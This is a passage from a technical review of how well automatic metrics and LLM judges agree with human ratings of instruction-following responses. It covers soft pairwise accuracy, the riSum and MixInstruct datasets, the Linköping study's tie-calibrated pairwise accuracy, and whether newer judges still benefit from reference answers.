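The same study suggests a cheaper improvement, which is to average a metric over the whole test set. Researchers usually average it over only the outputs that people have rated, which was 100 per system in these datasets. Using all 11,490 test documents narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. The same could work for instructions, where references are often available for more responses than researchers can afford to have rated. Using more outputs makes the metric's average more precise but doesn't remove the metric's bias.

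### Soft pairwise accuracy

Without ties, Kendall's tau depends only on the share of pairs that the metric orders correctly (τ = 2 × accuracy − 1). SemScore's tau of 0.879, for example, means that it ordered 62 of 66 pairs (94%) correctly. But a correctly ordered pair gets full credit even if the metric's preference could easily be due to chance.

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, propose soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how certain the metric and the human ratings are. For each pair of systems, it uses two p-values:

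SPA = average over pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

A p-value near 0 is strong evidence that A is better than B, a value near 1 is strong evidence that B is better, and 0.5 is no evidence either way. The test takes the difference between A and B on each instruction and repeatedly reverses the signs of these differences at random. The p-value is the share of these repetitions in which the average difference is at least as large as the real one.

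In the example at the start of this section, the metric's differences are 0.60, −0.05 and −0.10. There are eight ways to assign the signs, and four of them give an average at least as large as the real one, so the metric's p-value is 0.5. If people rated A one point higher on every instruction, only one of the eight would give an average that large, so the p-value for the human ratings would be 0.125. The metric then scores 1 on ordinary pairwise accuracy for choosing A, but only 1 − (0.5 − 0.125) = 0.625 on soft pairwise accuracy, because its preference for A comes from a single instruction.

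The finer scale of soft pairwise accuracy also helps to separate metrics. On English-to-German translations from 2022, ordinary pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, while the soft version gave each metric its own. With the soft version, 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed by a statistically significant amount, compared with 108 under ordinary accuracy. The 2024 WMT contest adopted soft pairwise accuracy as its official system-level measure.

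Soft pairwise accuracy depends on p-values, which vary with the number of instructions, so results from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable. With enough data, almost every p-value approaches 0 or 1 and the measure becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy. It can also penalise a metric for reliably detecting a small difference in quality that the human ratings are too noisy to show. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) points out that p-values measure neither the size of a difference nor the probability that it is real, and calls soft pairwise accuracy "a heuristic measure of agreement".

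The calculation requires a score for every response, so Thompson and colleagues averaged sentence-level BLEU scores instead of computing BLEU over the whole dataset.

### Using a metric to save human ratings

Gao and colleagues propose judging a metric by how many human ratings it can save instead of how well it agrees with people. In their method, the metric scores all the responses and people rate a small sample. The rated sample shows how far the metric is off, and the researchers correct for that:

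estimated difference = λ × (mean metric difference on unrated instructions) + mean of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on rated instructions

The factor λ sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose that λ is 1 and that A leads by 0.10 on the metric across 900 unrated instructions. On 100 rated instructions, A leads by 0.12 on the metric but by only 0.05 in human ratings. The estimated lead is then 0.10 + (0.05 − 0.12) = 0.03. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is biased.

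In tests on translations, 95% confidence intervals calculated using GEMBA alone, an LLM judge, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. BLEU also made the intervals narrower, but by much less than MetricX did, which is a metric trained on human ratings.

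If the metric can score many more responses than people rate, it saves about r² of the human ratings, where r is the correlation, across instructions, between the two systems' difference in human rating and their difference in metric score. A correlation of 0.5 would save about a quarter of the ratings. Gao and colleagues call the average of r² over all pairs of systems the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio.

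The metric in the variance calculation would save nothing, even though its averages correlated at 0.93 with human ratings. For any two systems, the difference in s is the same on every instruction and the rest is unrelated noise, so r is zero. The ratio therefore measures whether the metric detects on which instructions one system does better than the other, which a system-level correlation can miss completely.

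Because r is squared, a metric that consistently gets the order wrong can also score well, so the ratio shouldn't be used to decide whether a metric is safe to use alone. With few rated responses, the standard significance test produced too many false positives in simulations. Gao and colleagues offer a more reliable permutation test. They tested the method only on translation, so it is still unknown how many ratings BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore or BLEURT would save on open-ended instructions.

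## Ranking several answers to the same instruction: riSum and MixInstruct

Two datasets from 2023 test how well metrics rank several answers to the same instruction. In riSum, people rated three answers to each instruction, while in MixInstruct, ChatGPT ranked 11 answers to each. Both datasets use models that are now old.

### The riSum dataset

Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*, chose a narrow task in which every instruction is to summarize a document in some way. They took 100 documents from ten sources, including emails, news articles, Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, and had GPT-4 write three instructions for each. For example, one instruction for a business email is to give the purpose of an agreement mentioned in the email.

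Three models answered each of the 300 instructions: GPT-3.5 and two versions of PaLM 2-S, a small Google model. At least three people judged whether each of the 900 answers followed its instruction, then rated how well it did so from 1 to 5.

The raters agreed much more on the yes/no question than on the 1–5 rating. Over all answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for the yes/no question and 0.11 for the rating. When alpha was calculated for each instruction and then averaged, the values were 0.62 and 0.32. Because the raters agreed so little on the 1–5 ratings, even a very good metric could not match them closely.

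GPT-4 wrote one set of reference answers for riSum, and a larger PaLM 2 model wrote another. Skopek and colleagues chose models over people because earlier research had found that crowd workers often lack the expertise to summarise specialised texts well. They used the references to test BLEURT-20 (a later BLEURT checkpoint) and an average of three ROUGE variants, but not BLEU or BERTScore.

### Three measures of agreement

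For the yes/no question, the study reports the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the metric gives a randomly chosen answer that followed its instruction a higher score than a randomly chosen answer that didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of about 50%.

For the 1–5 ratings, the Kendall distance shows how well the metric ranks the three answers to one instruction:

d = (1 − τ_b)/2

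A distance of 0 means the metric ranks the answers in the same order as the human ratings, 0.5 is what random ordering would give on average, and 1 means the reverse order. When there are no ties, the distance is the share of answer pairs that the metric puts in the wrong order. The published figure is an average over 291 instructions, excluding the nine where all three answers had the same mean rating.

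The Pearson distance is 1 − |r|, calculated over all 900 answers at once. Its chance level is 1, not 0.5. As in the SemScore study, the absolute value hides whether the correlation is positive or negative.

The table gives all three measures in percent with their standard errors. The columns for tau-b and |r| are recalculated from the distances.

| Method | AUC | Kendall distance | Tau-b | Pearson distance | \|r\| |
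|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, GPT-4 references | 79.5 ± 1.9 | 35.4 ± 1.9 | 0.29 | 52.6 ± 2.8 | 0.47 |
| BLEURT, GPT-4 references | 78.5 ± 1.9 | 41.1 ± 1.9 | 0.18 | 50.9 ± 2.9 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE, PaLM 2 references | 71.1 ± 2.3 | 46.7 ± 1.9 | 0.07 | 60.8 ± 2.7 | 0.39 |
| BLEURT, PaLM 2 references | 71.8 ± 2.3 | 48.8 ± 1.9 | 0.02 | 54.4 ± 2.8 | 0.46 |
| Best LLM judge (PaLM 2) | 81.7 ± 1.7 | 37.1 ± 1.7 | 0.26 | 39.5 ± 3.1 | 0.61 |
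| Number of words | 42.2 ± 3.1 | 51.4 ± 2.0 | −0.03 | 71.0 ± 2.4 | 0.29 |

ROUGE's best tau of 0.29 is far below the 0.79 that ROUGE-L reached in the SemScore study. Much of this gap is expected because the 0.29 is an item-level figure, but the two studies also used different tasks and models.

With GPT-4's references, ROUGE ranked answers to the same instruction better than BLEURT did. Its lead of 5.7 points on Kendall distance is about twice the standard error of the difference (2.7 if the two errors are independent). BLEURT led on Pearson distance by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Kendall distance is the relevant measure for choosing between answers to the same instruction.

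The row for the number of words is another example of a misleading pooled correlation. Over all 900 answers, length had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. The correlation was probably negative, since the AUC was below 50%, which means that longer answers followed their instructions less often. Among answers to the same instruction, length had almost no relation to the ratings. Length apparently helped to predict which instructions the models handled badly, but not which of three answers was best. Skopek and colleagues write that counting words or sentences did worse than every other method on both kinds of rating, but on Pearson distance BARTScore (74.7%) and one of the LLM judges (80.0%) did worse.

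### References favour related models

Who wrote the references mattered more than which metric was used. With PaLM 2's references, neither metric's tau was clearly different from zero, given a standard error of about 0.04. GPT-4 may have written better references, and BLEUBERI examines the effect of reference quality. But a reference may also raise the scores of answers from models related to its writer, because related models tend to use similar wording.

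To check for this bias, the researchers compared each method's top-scoring answer with the one people rated highest, allowing for ties. ROUGE with PaLM 2's references picked exactly the same winners as people on 27% of the instructions and completely different winners on 48%. In 93.1% of these disagreements, ROUGE's winners included a PaLM 2 answer.

This figure needs a baseline because two of the three answers always came from PaLM 2. If people preferred the GPT-3.5 answer on half of the instructions and a metric picked its winner at random, the baseline would be 75%. Every disagreement on that half would favour PaLM 2, because both other answers came from it, and so would one in two disagreements on the other half. ROUGE's 93.1%, or about 134 of 144 disagreements, is too far above 75% to be chance. The two judges that used the same PaLM 2 model were at about 72%, so this test shows no clear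 sign of bias in them.

The same bias may have made the metrics look better with GPT-4's references. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both come from OpenAI, and people gave GPT-3.5's answers the highest ratings on average. A rule that always put GPT-3.5 first and ordered the other two answers at random would get a tau of about 0.17. GPT-3.5's mean rank was 1.75, so on average 1.25 of its two pairs would be concordant and 0.75 discordant. The third pair would add nothing on average, which gives (1.25 − 0.75)/3 = 0.17, or slightly more with tau-b's adjustment for ties. BLEURT's 0.18 is no better than this rule, which ignores what the answers say. ROUGE's 0.29 is higher, so ROUGE probably detected some differences between individual answers. References from a model unrelated to the three that wrote the answers would give a fairer test.

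*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo et al., 2026) measured this kind of bias directly with much newer models. The benchmark has 50 questions in Khmer. It scores a response by how many of its n-grams occur in a large set of model-written references, and by whether it contains certain keywords. In one experiment, four model families supplied ten references each. When the researchers replaced one family's references with those of an outside family, the model that had written the removed references scored about 0.03 to 0.05 lower. Replacing an unrelated family's references changed its score by less than 0.01. Other models in the same family as the removed references also lost points relative to the rest, most clearly in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families.

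Such a small difference can decide a close comparison. Including each model's own references when scoring it changed the ranks of eight of the 19 models. Loem and colleagues therefore exclude the references a model wrote when they score it, but keep those written by other models in its family. They also found that references from several model families cover more varied wording than the same number from one family.

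The benchmark was also less reliable at ranking good responses to the same question. A native speaker ranked the responses of four leading models and two small ones. The benchmark agreed with the speaker 97.4% of the time when a leading model was paired with a small one, but only 59.8% of the time when both were leading models, where guessing would give 50%. Its overall ranking of the six models still had a correlation of 0.94 with the speaker's. The speaker was the only rater and had also written the questions and the keyword rules.

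Skopek and colleagues recommend a reference-free method when no human-written references are available. This may not remove the bias, because LLM judges can also favour related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, eight judges each ranked eight responses. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own family.

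### Are ROUGE and BLEURT "not effective"?

Skopek and colleagues conclude that ROUGE and BLEURT "are not effective" at measuring how well models follow instructions, but their results support this only in part. With GPT-4's references, ROUGE had the lowest Kendall distance of all 20 methods in the study, although its lead over the best judge was within the margin of error. On AUC, they report that both metrics' confidence intervals overlap with the best method's. The best judge was clearly ahead only on Pearson distance. These results better match the paper's abstract, where they write that their new methods perform "on par" with metrics that use references.

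The conclusion fits the PaLM 2 references much better. The larger PaLM 2 model was more useful for judging answers than for generating ROUGE references, with an AUC of 81.7% against 71.1% and a tau of 0.26 against 0.07. The study didn't use GPT-4 as a judge, so it can't show whether the same is true there.

The judges also varied a lot. The best one averaged seven ratings from the same model. When three copies of that model discussed each answer to reach a shared rating, the AUC was 67.1%, lower than for either metric with either set of references.

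None of the methods ranked the answers well. Even ROUGE with GPT-4's references put about 35% of pairs in the wrong order, though some of these errors are due to noise in the ratings. Results could be worse on open-ended instructions, because good answers to them can differ more from the reference than good summaries, which have to stay close to the document.

### MixInstruct: choosing one of 11 responses

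MixInstruct covers a much wider range of instructions. Jiang, Ren and Lin created it in *LLM-BLENDER* (2023) for a system that collects responses from 11 open models, ranks them, and merges the best three into a new response. The dataset has 110,000 instructions with reference answers, and 5,000 of them form the test set. ChatGPT wrote 72% of the references, GPT-4 wrote 21%, and people wrote only 7% (calculated from the published counts).

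ChatGPT also judged the responses. For each test instruction, it compared all 55 pairs and either chose the better response or rated the two equally good or equally bad. The number of wins determined each response's rank.

The researchers then tested the effect of keeping the response with the highest metric score for each instruction. A lower mean rank is better.

| Rule for choosing a response | Mean rank by ChatGPT | In ChatGPT's top three |
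|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.14 | 29% |
| Always Open Assistant, the best single model | 3.90 | 52% |
| Highest BERTScore | 3.88 | 53% |
| Highest BLEURT | 3.77 | 55% |
| Highest BARTScore | 3.69 | 57% |
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65% |

Choosing by BERTScore or BLEURT was much better than choosing at random, but hardly better than always using Open Assistant. BERTScore's advantage of 0.02 in mean rank is negligible, since the standard error of each mean rank is roughly 0.04 (assuming ranks have a standard deviation of about 3). BLEURT's advantage of 0.13 is probably real but small. There was plenty of room for improvement, because even Vicuna, which came first most often, did so on only 21% of the instructions.

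The metrics also had the advantage of access to the reference, which a program answering real users wouldn't have. PairRanker, the ranking part of LLM-Blender, outperformed them without it. PairRanker is a language model that takes the instruction and two responses and predicts which response is better. It was trained on labels from BARTScore, yet it agreed with ChatGPT more closely than BARTScore did, possibly because lucky matches with a reference partly cancel out over many training examples.

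Jiang and colleagues also report how closely each method's ranking of all 11 responses matched ChatGPT's. The first two columns give these correlations, which appear to be averages over instructions. The last column gives the correlation between the 11 models' average metric scores and their mean ranks. It was recalculated from the published averages, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means agreement.

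| Method | Pearson r, by instruction | Spearman's rho, by instruction | Spearman's rho, model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.29 | 0.27 | not published |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | not published |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| BLEURT | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| BARTScore | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| PairRanker | 0.47 | 0.45 | not published |

BERTScore and BLEURT did only slightly better than BLEU and ROUGE-2 on individual instructions. BLEURT's average scores ranked the models almost as ChatGPT did, reversing five of the 55 pairs, but its correlation on individual instructions was only 0.32. BERTScore's averages were less reliable, partly because they placed Flan-T5 sixth, while ChatGPT ranked it last.

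BLEURT did slightly better than ROUGE in MixInstruct, but ROUGE did better in riSum. The two studies used different versions of ROUGE, and only riSum used human ratings, so they don't establish which metric is better at ranking answers to the same instruction.

### What a ranking by ChatGPT can show

MixInstruct has no human ratings. Jiang and colleagues couldn't afford them for so many responses and considered ChatGPT a good alternative. Other tests suggest that ChatGPT's individual judgements were poor.

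*AlpacaEval*, a toolkit for evaluating instruction-following models, compares judges with the majority view of human annotators on about 650 pairs of responses. ChatGPT agreed with the majority 57.3% of the time. Always choosing the longer response would have matched it 62.2% of the time, and a single human annotator did so 65.7% of the time. The best GPT-4 judge tested reached 69.2%.

ChatGPT's choices also depended on the order of the responses. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had it compare 80 pairs of responses twice, swapping their positions the second time. The result changed for 66 of the 80 pairs when the responses came from Vicuna and ChatGPT itself, and for 42 when they came from Vicuna and the weaker model Alpaca. In MixInstruct, ChatGPT apparently compared each pair only once, so any preference for the first or second position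 would have affected the ranking.

MixInstruct's mean ranks for whole models are better evidence than its ranks for single responses, because averages over thousands of instructions are more trustworthy. In *AlpacaEval*, ChatGPT was unreliable on single pairs, but its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ranking.

If ChatGPT's errors were random, the metrics would agree with people better than the table suggests. For example, if ChatGPT's ranks had a correlation of 0.5 with human ranks, BLEURT's 0.32 would imply a correlation of 0.32/0.5 = 0.64 with people. (The 0.5 is invented.)

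But this assumes that ChatGPT and the metric make unrelated errors, and ChatGPT wrote most of the references. If it tends to choose responses worded like its own, those responses will also tend to score well against the references, and all the metrics will seem to agree with ChatGPT better than they agree with people. Jiang and colleagues also state that ChatGPT was given the reference during its comparisons, although the prompt they print has no place for one. If it was, the errors would be even more closely related.

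The correlations show how closely a cheap metric reproduces ChatGPT's choices, which is useful to anyone who would otherwise pay for ChatGPT's judgements. They can't show that BLEURT agrees with people better than BLEU does, because a lead of 0.05 could come from preferences that BLEURT and ChatGPT share. A better test would have people rank the responses to a few hundred of the instructions with human-written references.

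## Short and long answers across twenty tasks: the Linköping study

Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), of Linköping University in Sweden, hired people to rate responses to 20 kinds of task, whereas MixInstruct relied on ChatGPT's rankings. Their paper, *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, tests ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GPT-4 as an LLM judge, but not BLEU or BLEURT, and reports short and long answers separately. On short English answers, ROUGE-L agreed with the raters nearly as well as GPT-4 did. On long answers every method did much worse, and it is doubtful whether some of them did better than a rule that ignores the responses.

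### The tasks, the models and the raters

The tasks come from Natural Instructions v2, which the SemScore study calls SuperNI. The researchers chose 20 of its 119 English test tasks and drew 15 random samples from each, for a total of 300 instructions. The published averages are consistent with 13 short-answer tasks and seven long-answer tasks (recalculated). Most of the short answers are a label or a single word, such as whether one sentence contradicts another or which person a pronoun refers to. The long-answer tasks include writing a title for a text and paraphrasing a question.

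The study used three base models, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 and GPT-SW3, which was trained mainly on English and the Nordic languages. The researchers trained each one to follow instructions in three ways, on English data, on a Swedish machine translation of the same data, and on an equal mix of the two. They tested the single-language versions in their own language and the mixed version in both. This gave four configurations for each base model and 12 in all, six tested in English and six in Swedish. GPT-3.5 also translated the test instructions.

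Three bilingual raters scored the responses from 1 to 3 for naturalness, relatedness and correctness. The study concentrates on correctness, which the researchers consider the most important criterion for a model's usefulness. The final rating was the one at least two raters gave, or 2 if all three disagreed, which happened with 6.5% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.63.

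The raters could see the reference answers, as in *REFINE-AF*. Seeing them is more likely to have biased the ratings of titles and paraphrases than the ratings of tasks with one right answer.

### Why tau is unreliable here

With only three possible ratings, many responses get the same one. In the average English task, 55.7% of pairs of responses had equal human ratings. GPT-4 with a reference gave equal ratings to 52.4% of pairs, but ROUGE-L gave equal scores to 35.5% and BERTScore to 10.4%.

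Ties put a ceiling on tau-b for any metric that rarely produces them. Suppose that 55.7% of pairs tie in the human ratings, and that a metric has no ties and puts every other pair in the right order. Its tau-b is then

0.443 / √(1 × 0.443) = 0.67

GPT-4 rates on the same three-level scale as the raters, so its tau can reach 1. Part of BERTScore's deficit in tau therefore comes from its finer scale rather than its ability to recognise a correct answer.

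In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch and colleagues give an example of how misleading tau-b can be when scores are tied. Six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it ranks one of the 15 pairs wrongly. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it misses all six ties. Their tau-b values are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77.

Tau is undefined for Task 034 because the raters gave every response a 1. In this task, a model gets a sentence with a gap, for example about someone who planted more tomatoes than cucumbers because they hated eating one of the two. The missing word is "cucumber", and the model has to change the sentence so that the answer becomes "tomato". The study's average taus fit 19 tasks instead of 20 (recalculated), so scoring some of these failures higher than others doesn't lower a metric's average.

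### Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration

Doostmohammadi and colleagues therefore used pairwise accuracy. With C for the pairs that metric and raters put in the same order, and T_hm for the pairs that tie on both sides:

pairwise accuracy = (C + T_hm) / all pairs

In the example with six translations, the first metric scores 14/15 = 0.93 and the second 9/15 = 0.60. The formula also works for Task 034, where a metric gets credit for every pair it scores as equal.

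A metric such as BERTScore rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so on its own it would miss nearly every tie. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, ε. The procedure tries every difference that occurs in the data as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose that four responses, A, B, C and D, have human ratings of 3, 3, 1 and 1, and metric scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.45 (invented numbers). The raters tied A with B and C with D.

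| Threshold ε | Pairs the metric ties | Correct pairs | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.07 | C–D | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | C–D, B–C | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | all six | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

The best threshold is 0.07. Raising it further treats B and C as a tie, although people rated them differently, before it does the same for A and B. The last row shows that a method that treats every pair as a tie scores exactly the tie rate of the human ratings, here 2/6.

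Deutsch and colleagues fit the tie threshold to each dataset they evaluate. The Linköping researchers fitted one threshold per metric over all the tasks: 0.061 for ROUGE-L in English, 0.133 for BERTScore and 0 for GPT-4. If they had fitted one to each task, a threshold as wide as the metric's whole range would have given any metric a perfect score on Task 034. The drawback of a shared threshold is that the same difference has to count as a tie for a one-word label and for a paraphrase. Short-answer tasks probably influence the threshold most, since there are nearly twice as many of them.

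Thresholds don't always carry over to other data either. Deutsch and colleagues fitted BLEURT's threshold on one year's translations and applied it to another year's. This changed the accuracy by only about 2% for English to German, but the threshold fitted badly for Chinese to English, where 23% of pairs had tied in one year and 41% in the other.

### How high is a good score?

Pairwise accuracy, unlike Kendall's tau, has no fixed value for a metric unrelated to the ratings, so a score of 0.55 can be worthless if more than half of the pairs are ties.

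Deutsch and colleagues tested metrics on English-to-German translations from 2022 and included a constant metric, which gives every translation the same score. The constant metric scored 0.534, and the best metric scored 0.605. Without a threshold, BLEURT scored 0.419, below the constant metric. Calibration, which sets the threshold, raised its score to 0.568.

The gap was even smaller for older metrics on the 2024 translations. DiIanni and Deutsch report scores of 0.429 for a method that ties every pair, 0.431 for BLEU, 0.435 for BERTScore and 0.542 for the best metric.

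For the 20 English tasks in the Linköping study, the corresponding baseline is the average tie rate, 0.557. This is the reference point for the overall scores below, rather than 0 or 0.5.

### The results

These are average pairwise accuracies for correctness. The study didn't test BERTScore in Swedish.

| Method | English, all | English, short | English, long | Swedish, all | Swedish, short | Swedish, long |
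|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with reference | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.54 | | | |
| GPT-4 without reference | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

On short English answers, ROUGE-L's agreement with human raters was within 0.04 of GPT-4's when GPT-4 was given a reference answer. When the answer is one word, ROUGE-L mostly checks whether that word appears, which is also what the raters had to check. A full GPT-4 evaluation of all the models and tasks cost about $100, while ROUGE-L costs almost nothing to run.

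The overall figures depend on the mix of tasks. ROUGE-L beats BERTScore by 0.09 because 13 of the 20 tasks have short answers. If the averages for short and long answers stayed the same, BERTScore would overtake ROUGE-L once about three quarters of the tasks had long answers (recalculated). A set of open-ended requests, like the 252 in the SemScore study, would have a larger share of long answers.

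ROUGE-L did worst on tasks with many good answers and few references. The researchers single out naming the subject of a politician's speech, writing a sentence that expresses a given relationship, and writing a title. ROUGE-L scored responses to these tasks lower than people did, as the weekend example at the start would suggest.

In Swedish, ROUGE-L's agreement with human judgements fell by 0.08 on short answers and hardly at all on long ones. The researchers also describe GPT-4 without a reference as less reliable in Swedish, but their table supports this only for short answers, where its agreement fell from 0.69 to 0.65. On long answers it rose from 0.50 to 0.57, and overall it barely changed.

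Most of the comparisons behind these numbers are between responses to different instructions. In one language, each task has 15 instructions with six responses each, which makes 90 responses and 4,005 pairs. Only 225 of those pairs, less than 6%, compare responses to the same instruction (calculated from the design). The study therefore mainly shows whether a score means the same thing across the instructions of one task. It is poor evidence of how well a metric chooses the best of several answers to one instruction, which riSum and MixInstruct tested directly.

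### What the reference does for GPT-4

Removing the reference from GPT-4's prompt lowered its agreement with human ratings by 0.25 on short English answers and 0.09 on long ones. Without the reference, GPT-4 rated responses too highly. Among responses that people had rated 1, its ratings matched theirs 88% of the time with the reference and 65% without it. For responses rated 3, the figure changed little, from 81% to 84%.

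The likely reason is that GPT-4 had to solve the task itself before it could grade the answer. It rated wrong answers highly, especially on hard tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

On the same three tasks where ROUGE-L was too low, GPT-4 with a reference was also too strict, apparently because it penalised good answers that differed from the reference. It was too lenient when the instruction was demanding. For example, one task asks for a paraphrase that changes as much of the wording as possible. GPT-4 often gave a 3 to answers that barely changed the wording, such as "Can I take my mountain bike…" for "Can I bring my mountain bike with me to this national park?"

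### Is BERTScore good on long answers?

Doostmohammadi and colleagues call BERTScore's results on long answers "promising". It scored 0.54, second only to GPT-4 with a reference, but it may not have beaten a rule that calls every pair a tie.

That depends on the tie rate of the seven long-answer tasks, which the paper doesn't print. It can be narrowed down from three published facts: the average over all 20 English tasks is 0.557, the figure given for its spread is 0.162 (assumed here to be the standard deviation across tasks), and Task 034 has a tie rate of 1. Let a be the average tie rate of the other six long-answer tasks and b that of the 13 short-answer tasks. Then

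1 + 6a + 13b = 20 × 0.557

(1 − 0.557)² + 6(a − 0.557)² + 13(b − 0.557)² ≤ 20 × 0.162²

The second line holds because differences between the groups can't exceed the total spread. Together, the lines imply that *a* is between 0.34 and 0.72, and that the average for all seven long-answer tasks is between 0.44 and 0.76.

All four scores on long answers lie inside that range, including BERTScore's 0.54 and the 0.58 of GPT-4 with a reference. If the long-answer tasks have the same tie rate as the average task, 0.557, then BERTScore, ROUGE-L and GPT-4 without a reference all did worse than always predicting a tie would have. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because the threshold was chosen to suit all 20 tasks together. On short answers, every method did better than always predicting a tie, since the lowest score is 0.69 and the tie rate, by the same calculation, is at most 0.62.

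Task 034 may also have inflated BERTScore's average. A correct answer changes only a word or two of the original sentence, and a failed one may leave it unchanged, so every response is likely to be close to the reference and BERTScore may have tied nearly all of them. If it scored 1 on that task, its average on the other six would be 0.47 (calculated). The actual figure isn't printed, so this is only a possibility.

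The taus are better evidence here, because they give no credit for ties and leave out Task 034. On long English answers, tau was 0.48 for GPT-4 with a reference, 0.37 for BERTScore, and 0.31 for both ROUGE-L and GPT-4 without a reference. So BERTScore contains some information about the quality of long answers, and because it has few ties, 0.37 is if anything an underestimate. Its lead of 0.06 over ROUGE-L comes from six tasks with 15 instructions each, which is enough to justify another test but not to recommend BERTScore for long answers.

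A fuller report would have separated tied pairs from ranked pairs. Deutsch and colleagues suggest giving precision and recall for each. For ranked pairs, recall is the share of human-ranked pairs that the metric ranks in the same order, so the all-ties rule would score zero.

### Wrong labels that score 0.66

Despite its 0.90 on short answers, ROUGE-L has a fault that shows up only when scores from different tasks are averaged together. In Task 1615, the model labels the relation between two sentences as "B_entails_A", "B_contradicts_A" or "B_neutral_A". ROUGE-L software typically splits these labels at the underscores. If the reference is "B_entails_A" and the model answers "B_contradicts_A", two of the three words match in the right order, so a completely wrong answer gets a precision, recall and F1 of 2/3.

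A correct answer can also score lower than that. Some models wrote "A. Michael Jordan" when the reference was "A". One of the three words matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.50.

Within Task 1615, the overlap does not reduce pairwise accuracy, because right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0.66, a difference far larger than the threshold of 0.061. Averaging over tasks causes the problem, as in this invented example with two models and two tasks. In the second task, the labels share no words, so a wrong answer scores 0.

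| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1615, share correct | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Second task, share correct | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Average share correct | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Task 1615, ROUGE-L | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Second task, ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Average ROUGE-L | 0.68 | 0.77 |

X gives more correct answers, but Y has the higher ROUGE-L. The shared words shrink every difference in Task 1615 to a third of its real size, so the task counts only a third as much as the other. Exact matching or shorter labels, such as "entails" and "contradicts", would help, but more samples wouldn't.

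The study's results for single models probably show the same effect. Over the six English configurations, pairwise accuracy averages 0.61 for ROUGE-L and 0.49 for BERTScore (both averages recalculated), compared with 0.75 and 0.66 when the researchers calculated it task by task. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the simplest explanation is that the figures for each model compare its responses across tasks, and the same ROUGE-L score can belong to a wrong label in one task and a good title in another. The accuracy of GPT-4 with a reference, whose ratings mean the same thing in every task, fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

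### The study's limits

The researchers warn that the results may not apply to languages whose structure differs a lot from English, and that other judges may behave differently from GPT-4. They used only 20 tasks because their budget for human ratings was limited. The published averages lack confidence intervals. This matters most for the long answers, where each task makes up a seventh of the average.

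All 12 configurations are small models by today's standards, and people rated their mean correctness between 32 and 47 on a scale from 0 to 100. Current models would get most of the short answers right, which would raise the tie rate and therefore the score of the all-ties rule.

### Do newer judges still need a reference?

GPT-4 is an old judge model, and newer judges might not depend on references as much as it did. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that references still help, but how much they help varies widely.

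Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison, in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They had 11 open models judge which of two responses was better, using five datasets with human judgements. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time under the researchers' own prompt without a reference and 79.1% with one. References also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

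Much of the gain came from telling the judge how to use the reference. An older prompt that only included the reference reached 74.0%, compared with 72.3% for the basic prompt without a reference. The gain also depended on the task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the best prompt with a reference reached 76.7%, but another prompt without one reached 76.5%. These judges were weaker than GPT-4o, which wrote the reference answers, so part of the benefit came from access to a stronger model's answers. Human-written references also helped GPT-4o.

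*RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well language models write and edit text, found that giving the judge a reference had a much larger effect. When the task was to write a whole text, the judge agreed with human preferences on 92% of pairs when it had the reference and 56% when it didn't. For editing, agreement fell from 90% to 64%. Both tasks involve long answers, for which the Linköping study had found only a small benefit.

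Later judges have also scored generously, as GPT-4 did. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges that rated single responses without a reference gave most of them high marks, which produced many ties. When a judge rated the same response repeatedly, at least one rating in five differed from its most common rating. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on reasoning about real medical cases that physicians had checked. The judges' specificity, the share of faulty reasoning they recognised as faulty, ranged from 0.04 to 0.41. Neither result shows that giving the judges a reference would have solved the problem.

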